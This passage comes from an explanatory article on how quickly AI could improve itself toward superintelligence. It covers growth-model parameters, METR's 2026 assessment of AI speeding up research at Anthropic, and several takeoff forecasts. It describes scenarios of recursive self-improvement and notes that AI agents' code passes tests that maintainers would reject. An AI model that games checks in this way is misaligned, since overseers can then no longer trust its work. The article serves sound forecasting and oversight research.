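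The calculation is useful, but it cannot support a confident conclusion. The engineers reported the fourfold gain in connection with Claude Mythos Preview, while the score belongs to another model. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the last eight points had produced the entire gain, the recent figure would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

The returns to research, r, matter just as much. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the reported gain would already exceed it. Published estimates of annual efficiency progress range from 1.5-fold at small scale to tenfold for all the methods used to build a model. If research inputs tripled each year, these figures would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. In a separate note, Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very loose" and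 a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They consider the most uncertain link to be how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

### Naam's calculation

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His estimate of the loop's strength builds on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply a much smaller gap, since 15% is less than twice 9%.

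The gap depends heavily on how much AI has raised research effort. With the model's other values unchanged, the gap is five to ten times only if AI has raised research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, rather than by a factor of four. A METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite gives good reason to prefer a number lower than four, because technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger.

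Faster workers also don't speed up every part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research input, making workers four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, and making them twice as productive multiplies it by about 1.3. The loop would then have to be between 5.3 and 10.7 times stronger, which almost exactly matches Naam's range.

But other reasonable values give a smaller gap. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that AI coding agents alone plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive, because Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If r is 1.89 instead of 1, a gap of 5.3–10.7 shrinks to 2.8–5.6. The gap would also be smaller now if the benefit per ECI point has been rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think.

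There are errors in the other direction too. Merged code is a poor measure of research progress, since AI can write a lot of code that contributes little. If companies' research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, because they are using many more AI researchers, the returns to research are lower and the gap is wider.

Naam's range is therefore plausible, but the same model also allows a gap close to zero. The range does not measure how far away an explosion is or how long takeoff would last. A loop that is five times too weak one year could strengthen quickly if AI learned to do the research tasks that currently hold it back. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, says he could be wrong and asks for better data.

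### When several loops combine

A test of the software loop alone can miss an acceleration that several weaker loops produce together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, develops a general theory of how the loops through software, chip design and investment combine.

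For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up progress in that field by 0.8% and in the other by 0.3%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they do accelerate. With more fields and unequal effects, the test uses the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects. If it is above 1, the fields together can sustain an acceleration.

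Chan and colleagues report that, according to the working paper, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. They add that researchers lack data on which tasks these are and how much they would slow progress.

The eigenvalue does not give the interval either. A combined loop could be strong enough to produce explosive growth but take years to complete its first few rounds, because better hardware usually takes years to build.

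### The missing experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would help more than further statistical work on existing data, which will not settle these questions. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much software progress each makes. If researchers with little computing power did nearly as well as those with a lot, computing power would be less of a bottleneck. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most chips to the projects and people they consider most promising, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the chips with the quality of the research.

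They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and separating the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. If most past progress came from better data, they would consider an explosion less likely. Data might be harder to improve with AI labour alone. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems could help design future training tasks.

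Gundlach and colleagues' retraining study comes close to the proposed test of scale, but it used past innovations and extrapolated to the largest models instead of training them. Nobody appears to have published results from the experiment with random computing budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed trials that randomly vary both researchers and computing power among the data they would like to have, and noted that such trials would be expensive.

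They suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

The survey would be easy to run, but doubling an input is too small a change to settle the most important question. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour raises research input by 40% if σ is 0.83 and by 41% if σ is 1. No manager could tell these apart, yet unlimited labour would speed up research at most 32-fold if σ is 0.83 and without limit if σ is 1. With a hundred times as much labour, research would speed up sixfold at the lower σ and tenfold at the higher, a difference that an experiment could plausibly detect. No company could hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but AI labour makes such a large increase possible.

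Only a few companies have enough chips to test ideas at the largest scales, and the results of even a successful experiment on today's AI might not hold for a much more capable successor. A commenter on a repost of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that experiments were the right approach. The commenter would rather study the tasks that AI must automate before an explosion could occur, and the abilities it still lacks, such as learning continually from new experience. That would help to predict when AI could take over research, but not how fast progress would be after that.

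| Unknown | What would measure it | Best estimate and range | Effect on the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | Growth in efficiency, staff, computing power and spending inside AI companies | Central estimates from 0.83 to 1.89; full ranges from 0.4 to 4 | 18.5 to 3.5 initial doubling times across the central estimates |
| Substitution between AI labour and experiments, σ | Trials that randomly vary labour and computing power by large factors | No reliable central estimate; Whitfill and Wu get anything from fixed proportions to substitutes | 60 to 3.5 initial doubling times if r is 1.89 before any adjustment |
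| Retraining | Length of training runs, and gains with and without a new run | Three months or more for a full run; no measured range for shortcuts | 15 months for five full runs in a row; about 3 months for ten runs if each is half as long as the last |
| Distance to the ceiling | Known limits on each part of an AI system, and tests of how far gains depend on scale | No overall estimate; a factor of two for a kernel at 50% of its limit | Little effect if distant; about double if just above the target and growth is otherwise exponential; no software-only takeoff if below it |

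## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

A growth model also needs a starting growth rate, which should be easier to estimate than the other parameters because researchers can examine past progress. But most of the relevant data belongs to AI companies. Outsiders got their closest look at this data in late 2026, when Anthropic let METR study its internal records for eleven weeks. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

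METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view, though they disagreed about some of the evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

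Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined test scores, staff numbers, the computing power used for training, and spending on AI agents over time. Cunningham and colleagues had asked AI companies to publish much the same data.

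METR also had scores for three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and the last in September or October. Outsiders looking only at public models would have missed the most recent progress.

Very little of this evidence is public. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder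 to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

The redactions are especially unfortunate for anyone trying to estimate the length of a takeoff. The public has a figure for the overall pace, but not the figures for algorithmic progress and bottlenecks that would help predict how it will change. METR acknowledges that people have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

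There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR had also thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and progress depends partly on how quickly a company adds computing power. The team therefore did not simply find what it expected. However, METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

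### A steeper line

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval does not cover every choice that METR had to make. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The low end seems to be unusual. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, almost every version of the analysis gave a figure of around two. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described.)

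A bigger problem is that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making its later progress look too fast, in which case the true figure is probably closer to 1.4. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, inflating their scores and making Anthropic's progress look small by comparison, in which case 1.9 is the better estimate. Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but 80,000 Hours reports that he came away convinced.

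Toby Ord raises a different objection, which also leads to a figure of about 1.4. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the latest year. If 5 of those points came from a one-off jump, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier pace.

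If Ord is right, later models should fall on a line that is higher than the old one but no steeper. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models fit this pattern but the unreleased ones do not. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models. METR saw the figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

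In a broader reply to Ord, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, which is a reason to give its figure more weight than the public scores alone justify, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell how much more.

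### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

This implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without that help would be 1.2. Anthropic's researchers may already have had some help from AI before October 2025, in which case the multiplier would be a little higher relative to a company that used no AI.

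METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more computing power in 2026 than in 2025, but it had been adding more every year, so computing power could have made the line steeper only by growing faster than before. New data, extra staff or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that these cannot explain why it has lasted so long.

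The timing also suggests that AI contributed to the acceleration. The line steepens around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. However, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens this evidence.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have helped because a company that moves chips from safety research to capability research can improve its models faster without any extra help from AI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic moved chips in this way.

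### Workers, teams and models

The highest figures for AI's contribution come from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), two of METR's reasons were that employees put little effort into their answers and that a faster worker does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to estimate such gains in speed accurately.

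Even if every employee had answered accurately, a worker's speed-up would not be the same as the increase in a team's output or in the pace at which models improve. A worker may finish each task much sooner, but the team still has to wait for experiments. The team may then produce more research, but models also improve because the company trains them with more computing power, and AI assistance does not directly speed that up.

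To estimate roughly how much difference this makes, suppose that computing power for experiments is fixed, that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 1, and that λ is 0.8, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that software research and larger training runs each used to supply half of all progress, and that training runs keep growing at the old rate.

| Workers' speed-up | Pace of capability progress if labour is a third of research input | Pace if labour is half of research input |
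|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1 times the old pace | 1.2 times |
| 6-fold | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 12-fold | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |

A twelvefold speed-up for workers is therefore compatible with a near-doubling of progress, but neither figure confirms the other. If labour is only a third of research input, making workers 12 times as productive would not double the pace. Some of the acceleration would then have to come from elsewhere, such as AI that designs better experiments or makes each one cheaper. The polls could also be too high or too low even if METR's estimate of the overall pace is right.

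The amount of code a company produces is a less subjective measure, but it is still hard to interpret. Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that its researchers were more than twice as productive, but he assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. He stresses that the conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

Eight times as much code can raise a researcher's output by much less than eight times. If the elasticity is again 1 and coding is half of the researcher's job, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding is a third of the job, output rises by a factor of the cube root of eight, which is two.

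The result also depends on whether researchers can make good use of the extra code. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and coding were half the work, even instant coding would only double the amount of research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note points out that it would also only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that researchers now write code they would not have bothered with before, and much of it may be worth less to them.

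Another commenter describes this happening in product development, where their team can test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. An Anthropic researcher told METR nearly the opposite, crediting some very promising directions entirely to people being able to give Claude ten ideas and see which ones work. These two anecdotes come from different kinds of work, so they do not settle how much the extra attempts are worth.

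Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI does. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude did almost none of this work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. This share doesn't directly measure how much faster research is going. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only a third faster. The speed-up could be much larger if AI also helped people with the other three-quarters, as it does at Anthropic.

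Claude's share of the work can also rise without any increase in speed. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that such measures ignore how AI changes the work a company does. If a team asks Claude to run a hundred small checks that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude's share goes up even if the checks contribute nothing.

Records of what AI agents did could reduce the reliance on people's opinions of how much faster AI makes them. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see whether the transcripts could provide an upper limit on productivity gains. This method measures how much time AI saves on particular tasks, so it would not show how much faster a company's models improve.

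### Tasks that are easy to grade

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Anthropic may have progressed more slowly on less clearly defined work. METR listed this as one way its estimate could overstate the acceleration, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Code written by AI agents can pass tests without being good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. This makes the scores a poor measure of how useful an agent is, but it matters less for measuring the rate of progress. If maintainers always rejected half of the changes that passed, the number of useful changes would grow by the same percentage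 as the scores.

The index may also miss some progress. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have recently helped solve problems that had been open for decades. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are getting closer to it.

Researchers can count discoveries instead of relying on benchmarks. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. An accelerating count would be good evidence that AI helps solve problems whose answers nobody knew beforehand. But a count treats minor and major findings alike unless researchers weight them by importance. It also rises when more people start using AI, even if the AI hasn't improved.

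A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a more detailed record of one small area of AI research. Contestants try to train a very small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In April, METR classified the improvements by whether people or AI agents had made them. The results are easy to verify, but agents could do well with a model this small and still help little with the hardest parts of training a large one.

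People still lead AI research at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Staff said that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, although they saw early signs that its independent contributions would soon matter more. The current multiplier therefore mostly measures how much faster people work with AI. It may be a poor guide to the speed of research done entirely by AI, the case in which the equations for a software intelligence explosion would fully apply.

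### The companies' own figures

Anthropic had been tracking its pace of research because of a commitment in its safety policy. The company set a threshold, which is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

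METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the threshold. Given the uncertainty in all of these estimates, 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2, so "roughly two" would have been a more accurate description than "not yet".

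Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a more cautious estimate, putting the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as thezvi reports. That range includes two, so it does not contradict METR, but it shows that Anthropic was not willing to say its pace had doubled six weeks before METR published.

According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since changed its position and states in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. It based this partly on what it expects from its next models, so the filing doesn't independently confirm that the pace had already doubled by October. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

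The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That goal doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going now. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so the pace at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could be quite different.

### What a doubling implies for the interval

METR's estimate helps in calculating the starting growth rate. If software efficiency used to triple every year, as in the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues used, and now grows twice as fast, it would double about every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. This assumes that software efficiency has sped up as much as test scores have, which can't be established from the public data.

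Even with the same doubled pace at the start, the length of the interval depends heavily on the growth exponent. With an exponent of 1, the pace stays constant and a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes just over three years. With an exponent of 1.2 it takes about 20 months, and with 0.8 it takes nearly seven years.

The uncertainty in METR's figure also makes the duration uncertain. If the pace stays constant, a thousandfold gain takes almost five years at 1.3 times the old pace and about two years at three times. These calculations also count from October 2026. If takeoff starts only when AI can do all AI research as well as human professionals, the growth rate at that point could be much higher or lower than it is now.

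80,000 Hours describes what would happen if the speed-up kept increasing, so that the first two years' worth of progress took a year, the next two took six months, the next two took three months, and the next two took six weeks. Anthropic would make what used to be eight years of progress in less than two years. If the multiplier stayed at two, the same progress would take four years. The two cases would look the same during the first year.

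METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This is some evidence against an early slowdown, and it has led several researchers to shorten their forecasts. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in its conclusion. Even without a bottleneck, progress might not accelerate, since it could hold steady at twice the old pace.

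The pace may still be rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates increased again recently, and adding newer models raised the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from 1.7 to 1.9. If the pace had been constant since then, adding those models should have left the estimate about the same on average. But the increase is small compared with the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it could easily be noise.

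METR could look for a trend by repeating the assessment in a year. If the power law already applies and the multiplier is now two, an exponent of 1.2 would raise the multiplier to about 3.6 by then, while an exponent of 0.8 would lower it to about 1.4. With a second estimate as uncertain as the current one, METR might be able to tell those two outcomes apart, but it would have trouble distinguishing either from a multiplier that had stayed at two.

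## Forecasts of the interval and how they have fared

Several researchers have forecast the length of takeoff despite these gaps in the data. Four of their forecasts are detailed enough to show how the inputs produce the result, but they measure takeoff between different start and end points.

### Davidson's distance and speed

Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100% by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) developers need to train the later AI than the earlier one. Davidson's best guess was ten thousand times as much effective compute, but he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible.

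Davidson estimated that with human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, so takeoff would last eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raised the estimate to 12 years, and letting AI speed up software research, chip design and the wider economy lowered it to five. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, and the median was three years. The median was lower partly because the increase in effective compute needed during takeoff can't be very large if human-level AI turns out to be fairly easy to train.

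The middle 80% of these runs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson widened the range to 0.3–20 years to allow for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in deployment.

His guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence rests on simpler reasoning. He expected AGI to make software research more than ten times as fast, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. At ten times that pace, efficiency would grow a thousandfold in a year if ideas did not get harder to find.

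Scott Alexander has since assessed some of the inputs used by Davidson and by Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier model Davidson extended. According to a comment quoting him under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both came close on spending and on the price of computing power, but algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. The 30% seems to fit Cotra better than Davidson, whose report has software doubling every year. But a 200% improvement is a tripling, so Davidson's figure was also too low. In his simplest calculation, tripling instead of doubling would cut the eight years to about six.

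According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data moves the model's median date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is a large correction to the estimated rate of AI progress, but how much progress AGI requires is still a guess.

### AI 2027 and the progress multiplier

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate the length of the scenario's takeoff. In their forecast, takeoff begins with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and in many copies. It ends with artificial superintelligence, an AI that is better than the best professional at every cognitive task, by twice the gap between the best professional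 and the median one.

Two milestones lie between these. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human at all of AI research, and again works faster and runs in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at an AI company.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long today's human researchers would need to complete it without AI help or extra hardware. They then divide that time by the progress multiplier, which rises during the step.

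| Step | Years for humans alone (median) | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 instead | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The step from coder to researcher requires four years of human work, which would take 9.6 months at a constant multiplier of 5 and just under two months at a constant 25. If the multiplier instead rises from 5 to 25, growing by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work, the step takes 4.8 months, with 3.3 for the first half of the work and 1.5 for the second. The 15% chance that the coder is already good enough to count as a superhuman researcher lowers the median to about four months,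 which matches the published figure.

Across all three steps, more than a century of human research fits into about a year. The 80% range for the whole takeoff is three months to more than 70 years.

Most of the inputs are judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the multiplier of 25. Listing every way such an AI could speed up research and multiplying the effects gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. A chain of estimates based on small surveys gave 26, and a more direct survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24. The close agreement between the last two surprised them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best.

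The 19 years come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that building an AI as good as a median company researcher takes ten years' worth of research, and guess that matching the best takes five more. That step multiplies total research by 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away on a logarithmic scale, so reaching it multiplies the total by 1.5 squared, from 15 years to almost 34, an increase of about 19. If the guess were ten years rather than five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19, and the calendar time for the step would rise from under four months to about eleven.

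Other forecasters expected slower progress. Four from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from coder to researcher, and three gave a median of one year for the step after that.

### Forethought's compressed years

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) measures the interval from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. Their model's three main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software.

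Davidson and Houlden estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would fit into a single year. They put the chance of more than three years at about 60%, and of more than ten at about 20%. Their model doesn't have superintelligence as its endpoint, so a forecaster who wants an interval also has to decide how far away superintelligence is. The chance of reaching it within a year of full automation is about 60% if it lies three years of ordinary progress beyond that point, and about 20% if it lies ten years beyond.

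### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with a new model in December 2025. The interval now starts with an Automated Coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding, and still ends at superintelligence. In a later update, the group explained that a company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Automated Coder is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. The model also includes two intermediate milestones, the SAR and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

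The model relies heavily on research taste, which means skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Once AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating without more computing power if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the median case, taste doesn't improve that fast. If it were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each took about 30% less time. Ten doublings would then take about 26 times as long as the first in the median case, compared with about 3.2 times as long in *AI 2027*. The actual model gives a smaller difference because it also includes growth in computing power.

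The change came mainly from a new estimate of how quickly taste improves, based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. The uncertainty is large. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This moved the median from more than three years to less than three.

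In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the group's model. The model now simulates the training runs that developers need before they can benefit from better software, which makes very short takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead also adjusted his forecast for the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. He gave each simulation a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months. The AI Futures Project explains that the maximums stand in for automated chip production, and the minimum for sequential steps that the model leaves out.

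| Forecast | Start and end | Median | Range | Inputs with measurements behind them | Inputs that were mostly guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to 100% | 3 years | 0.3 to 20 years (80%) | Past growth in spending, chip performance and software efficiency | Extra effective compute needed between the two points; compute needed for AGI |
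| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years (80%) | Very few; small surveys of researchers | Years humans would need; progress multipliers |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI research to a chosen amount of progress | None given as a duration | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in one year; 20% chance of over 10 | Past software gains and research inputs, used to estimate r | Initial speed-up; distance to the limits of software |
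| AI Futures Project, 2025–26 | Automated Coder to superintelligence | About 1 year (Kokotajlo); about 2 years (Lifland) | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 (Lifland, December 2025) | METR's time horizons; speed at which AI passed through the human range on other measures | Value of better research taste; how well those measures represent it |

The medians in the last row are the ones that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave in February 2026.

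### The record up to August 2026

Nobody has yet observed any of these intervals in full, so the track record covers only forecasts of dates and inputs.

The forecast dates have moved a lot. *AI 2027* depicts a takeoff in 2027, which was earlier than its own team expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 by publication and that other team members expected it later. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to November 2027 in August. The other two authors' medians in August were January 2029 and January 2030.

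Kokotajlo's median for the interval was about a year in both April 2025 and February 2026, although his expected dates shifted by a year or more in between. This stability doesn't show that the estimate was good. He wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the coming year, and that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular inputs.

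In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a leading programming benchmark, reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the forecast. They calculated that at this slower pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation stretches the takeoff by the same factor as the period before it. But the takeoff's length depends on how much AI speeds up research after it has taken over the coding, and a benchmark score from 2025 is weak evidence of that.

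AI's contribution to research speed, the most relevant input, had one of the worst grades. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, it was only 17% of what they had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By August, they put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

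### The update of 10 November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All of them now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

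The update says a company has a SAR if it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. The definition in *AI 2027* also required the AI to work 30 times as fast as the best human, in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers.

Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance that the AI-driven speed-up would reach 1.7 by November, the level METR's figures imply, at under 4%, and his distribution was the most aggressive in the group. On this measure, reality had gone from far behind *AI 2027* to five months ahead of it.

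The group got new dates from several simple extrapolations, most of which put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. One assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further. Another extends the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. Davidson contributed a toy model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration.

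The group also kept only the simulations from its main model that matched METR's estimate. Among these, the median date for the SAR was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most simulations that reached 1.7.

One weakness of this filtering is that the surviving simulations have combinations of inputs that the forecasters thought very unlikely in August. If the speed-up came from something the model leaves out, those simulations match METR's figure for the wrong reason and could be badly wrong about what happens next. The group looked for the cause of its mistake but reached no firm conclusion. It also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

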